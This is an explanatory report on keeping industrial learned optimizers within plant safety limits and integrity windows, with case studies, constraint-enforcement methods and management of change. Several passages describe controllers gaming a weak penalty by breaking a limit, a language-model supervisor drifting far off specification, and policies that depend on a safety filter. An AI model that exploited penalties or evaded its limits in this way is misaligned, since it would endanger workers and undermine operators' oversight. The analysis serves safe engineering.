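All these figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Samples of the same steel can rupture at quite different times in the same test, and *C* is not exactly 20 for every alloy. Corrosion thins the tube, which raises the stress and lowers *P*. If the thermometer reads 10 K low, the tube that seems to be at 900 K is at 910 K, and its life falls to about 53,000 hours. Engineers allow for this by assuming weaker steel than they expect to have, and by measuring the tubes for swelling during turnarounds.

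### What RP 584 leaves out

The second edition excludes several things from its scope, so a plant's windows may not fully describe where it can safely run.

RP 584 does not normally cover design limits, such as the imaginary reactor's 300 psig rating. The programme includes the reactor's standard limit of 230 psig, but not product specifications or the windows that keep a product up to standard.

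The windows typically apply only to fixed equipment such as vessels, pipes and furnaces. They exclude pumps, compressors, instruments and electrical hardware unless the site adds them. An optimizer that raised production could therefore run a compressor harder without approaching the limits of any window, and the plant would depend on the compressor's own protection.

A further exclusion covers some kinds of damage that happen during short, unexpected upsets or are strongly influenced by them. API gives three examples:

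- A vessel can crack suddenly during a hydrotest, in which staff fill it with water and pressurize it to check its strength.
- Some stainless steels that have been weakened by heat can crack while a unit is shut down, and staff prevent this by washing the metal with an alkaline solution of soda ash.
- Chlorides can crack stainless steel at low drain points during start-up, and staff prevent this by draining and drying the equipment first.

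Plants control such damage through choice of materials, design, and operating and maintenance procedures. In the second and third examples, people must complete a protective task at the right moment, and no upper or lower limit on a variable can replace it. Software that took over start-ups would need to get those steps from the procedures, because the list of windows would not include them.

RP 584 also excludes windows for other safety purposes, including "avoidance of operating error", where these are unrelated to equipment integrity. The 50% level limit at Texas City would probably have fallen under this exclusion, because too much liquid in the tower did not corrode or crack it. The same goes for a limit meant to give the crew ten minutes to respond when the reactor loses its quench. A company can still set such limits, and API recommends that it manage integrity windows and all its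 other operating limits in one system. But the company will have to get these limits from its hazard analysis, because a team that follows RP 584 and asks only how the metal could fail has no reason to produce them.

### Programmes that exist mainly on paper

A company can hire consultants to set integrity operating windows as a project with an end date, but maintaining them is ongoing routine work. It takes laboratory time, someone in charge on each unit, and training for every new process engineer. The benefit is preventing a leak perhaps ten years later, so a plant that stops taking samples saves money that month and sees no immediate harm.

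Practitioners report that programmes often lapse in this way. Hall, a consultant, has observed that some sites do not fully understand what the windows are for, many define windows without setting up a full programme to manage them, and those that do set one up fail to sustain it. Reynolds (2020), in *Potholes on the Road to IOW Implementation*, found pitfalls at every stage, from choosing the limits to introducing them on the units and maintaining them. Inspectioneering's *Intelligent Integrity Operating Windows* (2025) announced a webinar by the software company Antea, based on the premise that many facilities underuse their windows and treat them as static limits.

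Most of these observers sell ways to fix the problem. Hall and Reynolds work for engineering and inspection firms, and Antea was promoting windows linked to live data. They also see the plants that ask for help, which may be worse than average. Their accounts show that lapsed programmes are a familiar problem, but not what share of plants have one.

API's own decisions are better evidence, because staff from operating companies help write its standards. The task group for the second edition thought failed programmes were common enough to deserve a separate annex. The problem persisted in 2025. *Forging Inspection Excellence* (Wooten, 2025) reports that specialists from refining, chemicals, pipelines and offshore production met in San Francisco that year and discussed how to train staff, get departments to work together and show managers enough value to keep such programmes going. API's *2026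 Inspection and Mechanical Integrity Summit Program Guide* (2026) listed a talk for refiners called "Avoiding the IOW Illusion".

Cenosco, another software vendor, describes a refinery unit that started up with its damage mechanisms identified, its risk-based inspection studies completed and its windows documented. Nine months later, operators noticed the pressure falling in a separation drum and traced it to a major leak from the shell of a heat exchanger. Cenosco uses the case to argue for live monitoring, but one case from a vendor cannot show that monitoring would have prevented the leak. It does show that a well-documented unit can develop a major leak within nine months. Turnarounds are usually much further apart than that, so a plant that waited for the next one to check whether its windows were working would have found the problem too late.

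## How do learned optimizers run plants today, and who sets their limits?

In addition to a plant's safe operating limits and integrity operating windows, engineers and operators enter limits in the software that chooses the plant's setpoints. Conventional advanced process control has worked this way for decades, and the first learned optimizers have largely kept this arrangement.

### Limits in conventional control

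A predictive controller adjusts some variables, called manipulated variables, to keep others, called controlled variables, in range. The manipulated variables are usually the setpoints of ordinary control loops, and sometimes valve positions. According to *MPC*, a review of industrial practice by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, the controller runs every 30 seconds to two minutes. Each time, it calculates the best steady state it could reach within the limits, then plans a series of moves toward that state.

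Both sets of variables have high and low limits. Engineers commonly fix an outer range, and the board operator sets the working limits inside it. In the imaginary reactor, engineers might let operators set the high temperature limit anywhere up to 368 °C, just below the operating limit of 370 °C, and the operator on shift might choose 365 °C.

Suppose that more feed means more profit. Each extra 1% of feed needs a reactor 0.5 °C hotter and adds 0.8 percentage points to the load on the gas compressor. The reactor is now at 360 °C, and the compressor is at 92% load with a limit of 98%. The room for extra feed is:

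temperature: (365 − 360) / 0.5 = 10%

compressor: (98 − 92) / 0.8 = 7.5%

The controller raises the feed by 7.5%, at which point the compressor is at its limit and the reactor is at 363.75 °C. At night the air cools, and the compressor would need only 88% load for the original feed. The compressor could now handle 12.5% more than the original feed, but the temperature limit allows only 10% more, so the controller raises the feed by that amount and the reactor settles at 365 °C. By setting the limit at 365 °C, the operator in effect chose the night's operating temperature, though they may have thought of it only as a maximum.

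Hebert (2012) interviewed Richard McCormick, a systems integrator, for *Under the Hood with MPC*. McCormick says operators leave a "safety cushion" between the process and its constraints because they get tired, lack experience or have too many units to watch. He sees removing that cushion as a benefit of predictive control. He also warns that predictive control is not designed for abnormal situations, which is when operators would want the cushion back.

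Darby and colleagues report that when operators do not understand what the controller is doing, they informally restrict it by "pinching" its manipulated variables, which means setting the upper and lower limits close together. The controller stays on but can hardly move those variables. A plant that counts only the hours its controller is on would therefore overstate how much the operators let it do.

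Some worries about learned optimizers also apply to these older systems. Small errors in a linear model can give it a profitable degree of freedom that the plant lacks, and the optimizer will then make large moves to exploit it. Darby and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as controllers get bigger.

### What learning changes

Plant tests and model fitting often take more than half the time of a conventional controller project. A learned optimizer can use existing records instead. The vendor oPRO.ai typically uses six months to a year of readings at one-minute intervals, according to *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, by its engineers Linares and Spinner.

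Neural networks are attractive mainly because they can represent responses that change with conditions. In a simulated reactor, Linares and Spinner found that the effect of feed rate on a by-product varied more than tenfold across the operating range. Some effects reverse, as in a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline. It makes more gasoline as its reactor gets hotter, until it starts cracking the gasoline into gas. An optimizer using a linear model fitted at the lower temperatures would keep recommending more heat.

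Vendors use such models in two ways. In oPRO.ai's system, a search algorithm tries candidate moves on the network at each run, subtracts penalties for any limits they would break, and picks the best. Engineers can read the objective and the penalties, but not the network. Imubit, a vendor to refineries, uses its plant model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The trade-offs are in the policy's weights, so engineers have to find them by testing how the policy behaves.

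A well-run unit seldom operates near its limits, so plant records contain the least data where the bounds matter most. Evonik described in November 2026 how Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, avoided relying on records alone. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios from physics and measured material data, checked the simulation against the real plant, and trained neural networks on the results. The networks can cover states the plant has never been in, but any error in the simulation carries over to them.

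### Systems in use

The longest public record of a learned optimizer at work comes from a Japanese plant owned by ENEOS Materials, where a tower purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Neither ordinary control loops nor advanced process control had achieved this. A reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa (2022) and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed for such problems now moves the two valves directly.

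ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura described the company's reinforcement learning controller at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the team trained the controller on a simulator and sent it back for more training if engineers could not explain its behaviour. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its settings and manually entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it ran the tower by itself for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Over the following year, ENEOS says, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller was formally adopted, and it has been in routine use for more than four years.

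Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restrict the controller, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can stop the controller and go back to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. But on this tower they must then adjust two valves by hand four times an hour, which is harder for a crew that is out of practice.

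The 35 days without a takeover are weaker evidence of operators' trust than they seem. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have taken over, but they asked permission first. Staff say the operators are now comfortable with the AI.

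American refineries have mostly used learned optimizers on larger problems. Big West Oil in Utah runs Imubit's software on several units. Legrande, a specialist at the refinery, and a co-author from Imubit described its use in the trade magazine PTQ (2025). The first application was a distillation tower too small for its job. It often flooded, meaning that rising vapour held up the liquid and ruined the separation, so operators ran it cautiously. The optimizer adjusts the heat at the bottom and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top, and the refinery reports 2% more throughput. On another tower, operators had kept the diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5 to 10 °F above the minimum. With better predictions of the flash point, they cut that margin by about 4 to 5 °F.

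Imubit reports more than 90 refining applications. Its controllers write to the plant's existing advanced control or to the DCS. Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, says they send new setpoints every few minutes, after an initial period in which they only give advice. In one of Tan's cases, the controller runs a reactor harder while the catalyst is fresh and eases off later to preserve it. Imubit credits this with about 1.9% more yield over the catalyst's life. The controller therefore sets how fast the catalyst is used up, much as the owner of the furnace tubes set how much of their life to use each year.

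Two of oPRO.ai's optimizers run parallel trains of distillation towers at one refinery, and one has been in closed loop for over two years. A typical run involves 10 manipulated and 25 controlled variables. Another of the company's systems acts one level higher, sending targets to existing advanced controllers every five minutes.

Evonik Oxeno's software, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, shows recommendations on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to follow them. The company reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications, partly because operators could trim the margins they had kept to protect product quality.

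Honeywell is attempting something more ambitious at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept in which AI agents detect abnormal situations and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. McCormick thought predictive control was unsuitable for such situations. Honeywell also expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants. Both changes would make it harder for operators to take over if the agents failed during an upset.

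The Chinese company SUPCON has a model trained on time series from plants. Its founder, Chu, suggests in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry* that such models could replace both advanced process control and real-time optimization. In November 2026, SUPCON announced that the model was helping the petrochemical company Chambroad move toward autonomous operation (PR Newswire, 2026).

| Plant | What the software does | Published description of its bounds |
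|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials | Moves two valves | Rule-based limits; level within 5% of target |
| Big West Oil | Writes to advanced control or the DCS | Constraints that users define and operators adjust |
| Refinery using oPRO.ai | Acts on 10 variables every minute | Safety, quality and other constraints, set as operator limits |
| Evonik Oxeno | Recommends operating points | The operator decides |
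| Borouge | Recommends and, in a trial, acts | No details in the announcement |

Nearly all the performance figures come from vendors or from customers speaking alongside them. Companies whose optimizers disappointed have little reason to publish. The published cases are therefore good evidence that learned control can run a unit for years, but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

### Explanation and the off switch

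Discussing AI advisers in Chemical Processing's 2026 article *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at Dow, said that when software behaves in ways nobody can explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". Dow's specialists tested AspenTech's AI adviser on a couple of conventional controllers and learned little that their existing monitoring screens did not show. Dow has not given the adviser to operators because it costs too much for the value it adds.

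The remark applies more strongly to closed-loop optimizers. An operator can safely ignore a puzzling recommendation, but an optimizer that makes such a move itself will continue until someone stops it.

Linear models do not guarantee that operators understand the controller either. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told the magazine about two operators who had equipment failures on the same type of unit under conventional advanced control. One had a cooling fan with a broken belt, realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted its model to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could explain a feed cut only by saying that the controller had done it. The mathematics was equally simple in both cases, so the difference was in what the operators knew about the process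 and its controller.

Vendors have responded with screens that show planned moves and predicted results. A board operator quoted in Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control* says the plots make it clear which moves the unit will make, though Imubit probably chose a satisfied customer to quote. An operator who can see the next move can stop it in time, but the plots don't explain why the optimizer selected it. AspenTech's Heiko Claussen says asking a general-purpose language model for the reason would be worse, because it might invent a plausible one.

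The industry's own guidance also stresses explanation. A committee of American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the US refiners' trade association, wrote a white paper on AI-based advanced process control (APC) with an employee of Imubit, a supplier. According to Buenemann's summary, *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*, the paper calls for rigorous change management, ways to evaluate and retrain models, and tools that let plant staff question a model and build their own. Buenemann also works for Imubit, so the supplier's staff helped write the guidance and wrote the summary.

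The Big West refinery and Imubit deliberately started with a simple tower, where the crew could follow the optimizer's moves. They aimed to build the deepest trust among the people who could switch the software off. Good results came within a day or two and gave operators sound reasons to trust the optimizer in normal operation, but operators could learn little from such a short period about how it would handle a failed instrument.

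### Where the bounds come from

According to the published accounts, an optimizer's bounds come from people rather than from limit tables. At Imubit's customers, process engineers enter the unit's constraints, and operators tighten or relax them in real time. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* adds that engineers set how far operators may adjust them, as in conventional control. The two Imubit pages that describe this arrangement don't mention safe operating limits or integrity operating windows. The most prominent constraints in the case studies, such as flooding and flash point, protect production and quality.

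Safe operating limits are set more formally. At a Canadian process safety meeting, the refiner NWR described how its process engineers derive these limits from hazard studies while its integrity engineers manage the integrity operating windows. The two groups review both sets together for gaps and overlaps, and any change to a safe operating limit goes through management of change. An operator who moves an optimizer's limit from 363 to 365 °C during a shift does so without a hazard study, joint review or management of change.

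That is reasonable as long as the operator's whole range lies inside the other limits. An optimizer needs tighter bounds than the safe operating limit anyway, and engineers have to choose them, many probably by consulting the limits table.

Plants struggle to keep their limits consistent after setting them. Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning* reported in 2012 that most sites ran several control applications, each with its own limits, which sometimes conflicted for the same measurement. Hexagon's *Operational Limits for Industrial Facilities*, from a company that sells a remedy, describes limits scattered across drawings, control systems and spreadsheets that belong to different departments. Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a 2026 guide from another vendor, recommends using a plant's known boundaries to set its safe limits, alarms, trips and procedures, but does not include an optimizer's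 limits in that list.

The furnace from the previous section has a standard limit of 910 K on its tubes, and its optimizer holds them at 909 K. Suppose inspectors find at the next turnaround that the tubes are thinner than expected, and the integrity engineers lower the limit to 900 K. Unless someone also changes the limit in the optimizer, it will keep running the tubes at 909 K whenever that is profitable. The integrity engineers will receive reports of a long excursion, while the board operator sees a controller working normally within its limits.

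## Can existing limits be turned into constraints that a learned optimizer obeys?

The furnace's optimizer kept running too hot because nobody had copied the new limit into it, which sounds easy to fix. Plants already have most of what an engineer needs to constrain an optimizer. Their limits are written down as numbers, and specialists have reviewed them. Each one converts directly into a bound:

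lowest allowed value ≤ measured value ≤ highest allowed value

For the imaginary reactor, the high safe limit becomes *T* ≤ 385 °C. The rule that protects cold steel becomes *T* ≥ 120 °C whenever the pressure is above 75 psig. Software can check hundreds of such bounds every minute, around the clock, whereas OSHA's inspectors found many instances of operators departing from written procedures. If the software fails, the safety instrumented system still has its own sensors and valves, so a mistake in a constraint should normally cause a shutdown rather than an explosion.

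An optimizer chooses setpoints and valve positions, but most limits apply to what the process does afterwards. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned optimizer that controlled the cooling plants at a university and a commercial complex. The software could guarantee that it would meet the 59 constraints on the optimizer's actions. Another 24 constraints applied to later measurements, such as water temperatures, and the software could only predict whether it would meet them.

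### Four ways to enforce a bound

If a heater's outlet must stay below 400 °C, engineers could train the optimizer with a penalty that deducts points whenever the outlet exceeds that limit. Say that running at 398 °C instead of 395 °C earns 30 extra points an hour but breaks the limit once every 50 hours on average. A penalty of 1,000 points then deducts only 20 points an hour, so the optimizer scores highest by continuing to break the limit. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the deduction is 40 points an hour, and running at 395 °C scores higher.

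*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that suitable penalties are hard to find and that even a good one does not guarantee strict compliance. Some algorithms adjust the penalty automatically during training until violations fall to an allowed average. Whether the penalty is fixed or adjusted, the result depends on the training data or simulation containing the same disturbances as the plant. If the real heater broke the limit every 20 hours instead of every 50, the 2,000-point penalty would have averaged 100 points an hour, but the finished policy would have no way to adjust for that.

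A clamp restricts the setpoint directly. If the optimizer asks for 405 °C, the control system passes on 398 °C. This works at every step and needs no model, but it only covers the setpoint. When the feed rate drops suddenly, the outlet gets hotter before the controller can cut the fuel, and an overshoot of 4 °C is enough to break the limit:

402 °C = 398 °C + 4 °C

Lowering the clamp to 396 °C would keep this peak to 400 °C but would reduce production somewhat. A clamp with a margin also relies on a model, even if that model is a single number, such as the 4 °C overshoot predicted here. A larger drop in feed might cause an overshoot of 7 °C, and an optimizer that moves the setpoint more often than the operators did might cause overshoots that nobody has recorded.

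The optimizer can instead solve a constrained problem at each step, as conventional predictive controllers do. It predicts the results of many possible moves, discards those that would break a limit, and picks the most profitable of the rest. Every five minutes, the software that Luo and colleagues built tried about 100,000 combinations of settings. It made its predictions with several neural networks and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A combination passed only if:

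average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

The software adds a safety margin of α times the spread to the predicted peak, so a larger α gives a wider margin. If α is 2 and the spread is 0.8 °C, the margin is 1.6 °C. A heater setpoint of 397 °C with a predicted peak of 399 °C fails because 399 + 1.6 = 400.6 °C, which is over the limit. A setpoint of 396 °C with a predicted peak of 398 °C passes, at 399.6 °C.

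The constraints hold if the predictions are right, but some predictions for the cooling plants were badly wrong at first. The old controller had hardly varied some settings, so the networks learned to predict from the other readings alone. They still scored well on ordinary accuracy tests. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted effect made physical sense. The same fault could occur in a refinery unit whose operators have held a temperature steady for years. The spread of the networks' predictions would be little help in detecting it, because networks trained on the same records can make the same wrong prediction.

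Sometimes no move satisfies every limit. Luo and colleagues found combinations of constraints that left no permitted action, and had to ask the facility managers which ones were necessary. A common remedy is the soft constraint, which lets a variable exceed its limit but applies a large penalty when it does. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain that in mathematically well-behaved problems, a large enough penalty makes the software exceed a limit only when it has no alternative. Engineers then need to rank the limits so that the software exceeds a product quality limit before a safe operating limit.

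Some researchers use past operation as the boundary. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) trains an optimizer on records of start-ups and product changes. At each step, the optimizer looks for the move with the highest long-term value after subtracting a penalty for leaving the region the records cover. The penalty keeps the optimizer where its predictions are most reliable, but the records may include unsafe operation, as the start-up records at Texas City did.

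### Filters and the point of no return

A filter is separate software that checks each move the optimizer proposes and changes only the unsafe ones. Engineers can put it behind any optimizer and check it without understanding the optimizer's weights. This makes it the most promising of the four methods for a plant that has to justify its safeguards to an inspector.

A filter has to look ahead because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a system can be within its limits and already be unable to avoid breaking them. Suppose the heater's outlet is at 394 °C and rising by 4 °C a minute. Cutting the fuel as fast as possible slows the rise by 1 °C a minute every minute. The outlet therefore goes on heating for four minutes and gains another 8 °C:

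peak = 394 + 4² / (2 × 1) = 402 °C

The outlet will break the limit whatever anyone does, although the reading is still 6 °C below it. To prevent this, the filter has to keep the temperature *T* and its rate of rise *r* within a combined bound:

*T* + *r*²/2 ≤ 400

When the temperature is rising at 4 °C a minute, the optimizer must start cutting the fuel by the time it reaches 392 °C. The states that satisfy this bound form an invariant set, which means that from any state in the set, some available move keeps the heater inside the set.

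Finding such a set for a whole process unit is much harder. The most complete method works backward from the states that break a limit, using a grid of every combination of the variables' values. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical maximum for this kind of calculation at six variables, but even a simple simulated distillation column can have more than eighty.

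A predictive safety filter avoids the full calculation. Before allowing a move, it searches for a series of later moves that would bring the plant to a small region known to be safe. If it finds one, it allows the move. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest move from which the plant can reach that region. The filter can keep the plant within every limit at every step, provided that the model is accurate, disturbances stay within the size the engineers assumed, and the plant can remain in the safe region indefinitely.

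A car can easily meet that last condition because it can stop. In simulated driving tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports no violations for a filter that relied on stopping. A learned filter greatly reduced violations but had no formal guarantee. A hot reactor has no equivalent of a brake, since its contents may keep reacting after the feed stops, and an emergency shutdown has risks of its own. Engineers would have to identify a stable standby state and show that the plant could reach it from any state in which the optimizer might run it.

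They would also need a model good enough to search for the way back. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that detailed dynamic simulations cost so much to build and maintain that most processes will not have one. The plants that most need a filter may therefore be unable to build a reliable one. Many of them do have linear models, which their conventional predictive controllers use, and these models could support a filter near normal conditions if engineers allowed wide margins.

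The same researchers offer a "safety layer" that learns from data and needs less computation. In their test on a simulated polymerisation reactor, a neural network predicts how far each proposed move would leave the temperature and polymer concentration from their setpoints, and the layer adjusts the move to reduce that deviation. This can keep a reactor steady, which often helps safety, but the deviation measure includes no limits. Engineers would have to add the plant's limits to the measure before the layer could enforce them, and the corrections would still depend on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

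### Average compliance and safety during training

Much of the research on constrained reinforcement learning uses weaker limits than a plant does. The standard formulation caps the expected total of violations. Suppose the heater is allowed an average of one minute a day above 400 °C. A policy that stays below 400 °C for 99 days and spends 100 minutes above it on the hundredth day meets the constraint.

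Other methods are stricter and require the software to stay within a limit with a set probability at each step. Even at 99%, an optimizer that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, could still break the limit about three times a day. Bloor and colleagues conclude that process plants typically need constraints that hold at every step, both during and after training, whereas the standard methods mainly ensure that a trained policy complies on average.

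Training is a separate hazard because reinforcement learning tries unfamiliar moves to see whether they are better. This does no harm in a simulation, and software that learns only from past records makes no moves during training. But the optimizer in the two cooling plants was training on real equipment. It retrained every day on new data and sometimes chose a move partly to learn from it, so its constraints had to hold during training.

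A filter can protect the equipment during training, but the optimizer may come to depend on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A policy trained behind a filter performed well with the filter running but much worse without it. Policies that were also penalized for unsafe moves during training could manage without the filter. This matters because staff do bypass safeguards, as they did at the slurry plant. If the filter is the only thing keeping an optimizer within its limits, the control system should switch the optimizer off whenever someone bypasses the filter.

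### Results from simulated and real plants

Restricting the software's choices seems to work better than penalizing bad ones. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) simulated an industrial reactor that makes polymer in batches. They trained 288 versions of a policy that controlled the feed and cooling directly, with a heavy penalty for breaking limits. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through.

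They then let the software choose only the 14 numbers in an ordinary operating recipe, such as how fast to increase the feed and what temperature to hold. With the penalty still in place, the trained policies this time broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished each batch more than an hour faster, on average, than a hand-tuned recipe. The hand-tuned recipe and a predictive controller with a perfect model also rarely broke limits, doing so in at most 0.03% of states. Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging but not conclusive, since a policy that broke a limit in one batch out of 20 would still have about an 8% chance of finishing all 50 without one.

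Starting from a controller that already works also helps. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) simulated a reactor based on one in a real incident, where the reaction can run away if the temperature exceeds 480 K. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm exceeded that limit once in one training run and nine times in another. Their neural network, which began as an exact copy of a linear predictive controller and learned small corrections, never exceeded it in training.

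However, nearly all of this network's good performance on this reactor came from the conventional controller it copied. Learning reduced its average cost in ten tests by only about 2%, from 94.3 to 92.2, and made the result slightly worse in four of them. The standard algorithm's average cost after training was above 600 in both runs. A plant would have to decide whether a 2% improvement was worth having a controller that changes as it learns.

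In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) used a filter to screen the purity targets that a language model chose every five minutes for a simulated distillation column. The filter, which Rosenthal calls a gate, copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked nine constraints. If any failed, the filter used the last targets it had accepted.

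Without the gate, the language model sometimes responded to a disturbance by proposing whatever composition the column had drifted to, instead of the specification. In one case the impurity in the bottom product, which should have been 1%, reached 69%. The gate stopped such drifts near the 3% limit, but only after allowing the early steps, because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. The gate also blocked one of the language model's attempts to return to the specification. Rewording one line of the prompt reduced the number of test runs that drifted from six in ten to none.

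The gate's most common problem was simpler and accounted for 534 of its 590 interventions. The top product's target purity and the gate's upper limit were both 99%. The column's ordinary controller often settled slightly above the target, so the gate blocked good moves. In 221 cases it rejected the specification and then substituted the same one. At one operating point all 50 runs stopped at the first step, because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on.

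A refinery could easily repeat this mistake, since the most profitable setpoint is often right at a limit. The gate also had a better model than any plant could give it, because it made its predictions with a copy of the simulation it was protecting. Those predictions could be wrong only when a new disturbance occurred.

All of these experiments were simulations. The strongest test on real equipment is still by Luo and colleagues, who alternated their optimizer with the existing rule-based controller day by day for three months at each of two sites. The optimizer used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the constraints on measurements most of the time, at about the same rate as the existing controller. That is a success for a cooling plant, where a violation usually means a warm building, but it would not be good enough for a safe operating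 limit.

Learned optimizers have also run coal-fired boilers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one that learned from past records and improved combustion at four large power plants in China, in experiments lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. Tests this short can show whether the software breaks an immediate limit, but not whether it wears out the boiler tubes. In data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that training a controller to imitate existing control and then correcting its actions led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting its reward. The same review finds that evidence from real use lags well behind the development of algorithms.

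### Integrity operating windows as constraints

The experiments mostly tested limits that matter within minutes or hours. Integrity operating windows also include limits that matter over longer periods, and their three levels need different treatment.

| IOW level | Example | Form of the constraint | What the optimizer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Reactor pressure | A bound at every step | A live measurement and a model of the next few minutes |
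| Standard | Heater-tube temperature | A running total of damage | A damage formula and the tube's temperature history |
| Informational | Nitrogen in the feed | Usually none | Laboratory results, which come too late |

Critical limits work well as hard bounds because the plant may not spend any time outside them. But the optimizer needs a live measurement of the variable, so it could keep to the pH limit at the top of the crude tower only if the plant had a pH meter there.

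Standard limits are where a simple bound fails most clearly. The furnace tubes described earlier would last 100,000 hours at 900 K. Suppose they have an alarm at 920 K, and engineers enter that as the optimizer's upper bound. Hotter running is more profitable, so the optimizer holds the tubes at 915 K, just far enough below the alarm to avoid crossing it. The Larson-Miller relation gives their new life:

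log₁₀ *t* = 22,500 / 915 − 20 = 4.590

*t* ≈ 38,900 hours

The tubes now last less than four and a half years instead of more than eleven, yet the optimizer never crosses the 920 K limit, so a clamp or filter built on that limit would never intervene.

The constraint should apply to the damage itself. With the owner's allowance of 10% of the tubes' life a year, the optimizer has to satisfy:

sum over the year of (hours at each temperature ÷ life at that temperature) ≤ 10%

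At a constant 915 K the total would be 22.5%. The highest constant temperature that meets the constraint is about 902 K. The optimizer could still set the temperature to 915 K when that was especially profitable, for up to about 790 hours a year if it kept to 900 K for the rest of the year.

This has the same form as the allowance for total violations, which was too weak for a critical limit, but it suits creep because creep accumulates. The only change is that the total must hold for this furnace rather than on average over many simulated ones, so the software has to track the life already used.

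An optimizer that plans only a few hours ahead would also use up the year's allowance too soon. At 915 K, the whole 10% would last about 162 days. Engineers can prevent this by recalculating the temperature ceiling each day from the remaining allowance. After 100 days at 915 K, for example, the ceiling for the other 265 days would be about 892 K. Operators would then see how much running hot had lowered the ceiling while they still had time to adjust.

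Long-term constraints like this are hard to combine with quick decisions. The cooling plants had a rule that the chillers should share the running time evenly over several weeks. Luo and colleagues didn't let their optimizer control the order in which the chillers started and stopped, because it worked on such a different timescale from the other decisions. A plant could do something similar with creep by having engineers or a slower program set the daily ceiling, which the optimizer would treat as an ordinary bound.

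Some standard limits lack a formula as convenient as the one for creep. For sulfur corrosion, engineers can add up the estimated metal loss from each crude and correct the total when inspectors measure the pipe. Where there is no usable formula, they can give the optimizer a timer that counts the hours outside the limit.

Informational limits are mostly unsuitable as constraints. If the laboratory measures nitrogen once a week, an optimizer that acts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions between samples. Software could estimate nitrogen from other readings, but the estimate would be least reliable just after a change of crude, when it mattered most. The optimizer could do little about the nitrogen anyway. It would be more practical for specialists to keep watching the samples and, when nitrogen rises, tighten a bound on a variable the optimizer controls, such as the minimum temperature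 allowed where the salts form.

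## Which changes must be reviewed first, and does retraining an optimizer count?

People can later change any of these constraints, and the optimizer they limit may itself change whenever it retrains. Engineers developed management of change mainly for pipes, valves and procedures, so deciding when it covers a neural network's weights takes some interpretation.

### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

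On 1 June 1974, an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers and injured 36. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a row of reactors. When one reactor cracked, staff removed it and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary 20-inch pipe to keep production going. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, they did this without fully assessing the risks or knowing why the reactor had cracked, and the pipe was not formally designed or tested.

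The pipe ruptured and the escaping vapour exploded. HSE records that 18 people died in the control room and nobody escaped from it. *Safety under scrutiny*, by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, reports that the official inquiry accepted that the temporary pipe had most likely failed by itself, releasing 10 to 15 tonnes of boiling cyclohexane. HSE says a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. Either way, the plant was running with a pipe that nobody had properly designed. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant.

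### What paragraph (l) requires

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's rule, as published on eCFR, applies a similar principle to American plants. Employers must have a written system for managing any change in the chemicals, technology or equipment of a hazardous process, or in how staff run and maintain it. The system must also cover changes to facilities that affect such a process. Before any change, someone must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to operating procedures, the time period it needs, and who must authorize it.

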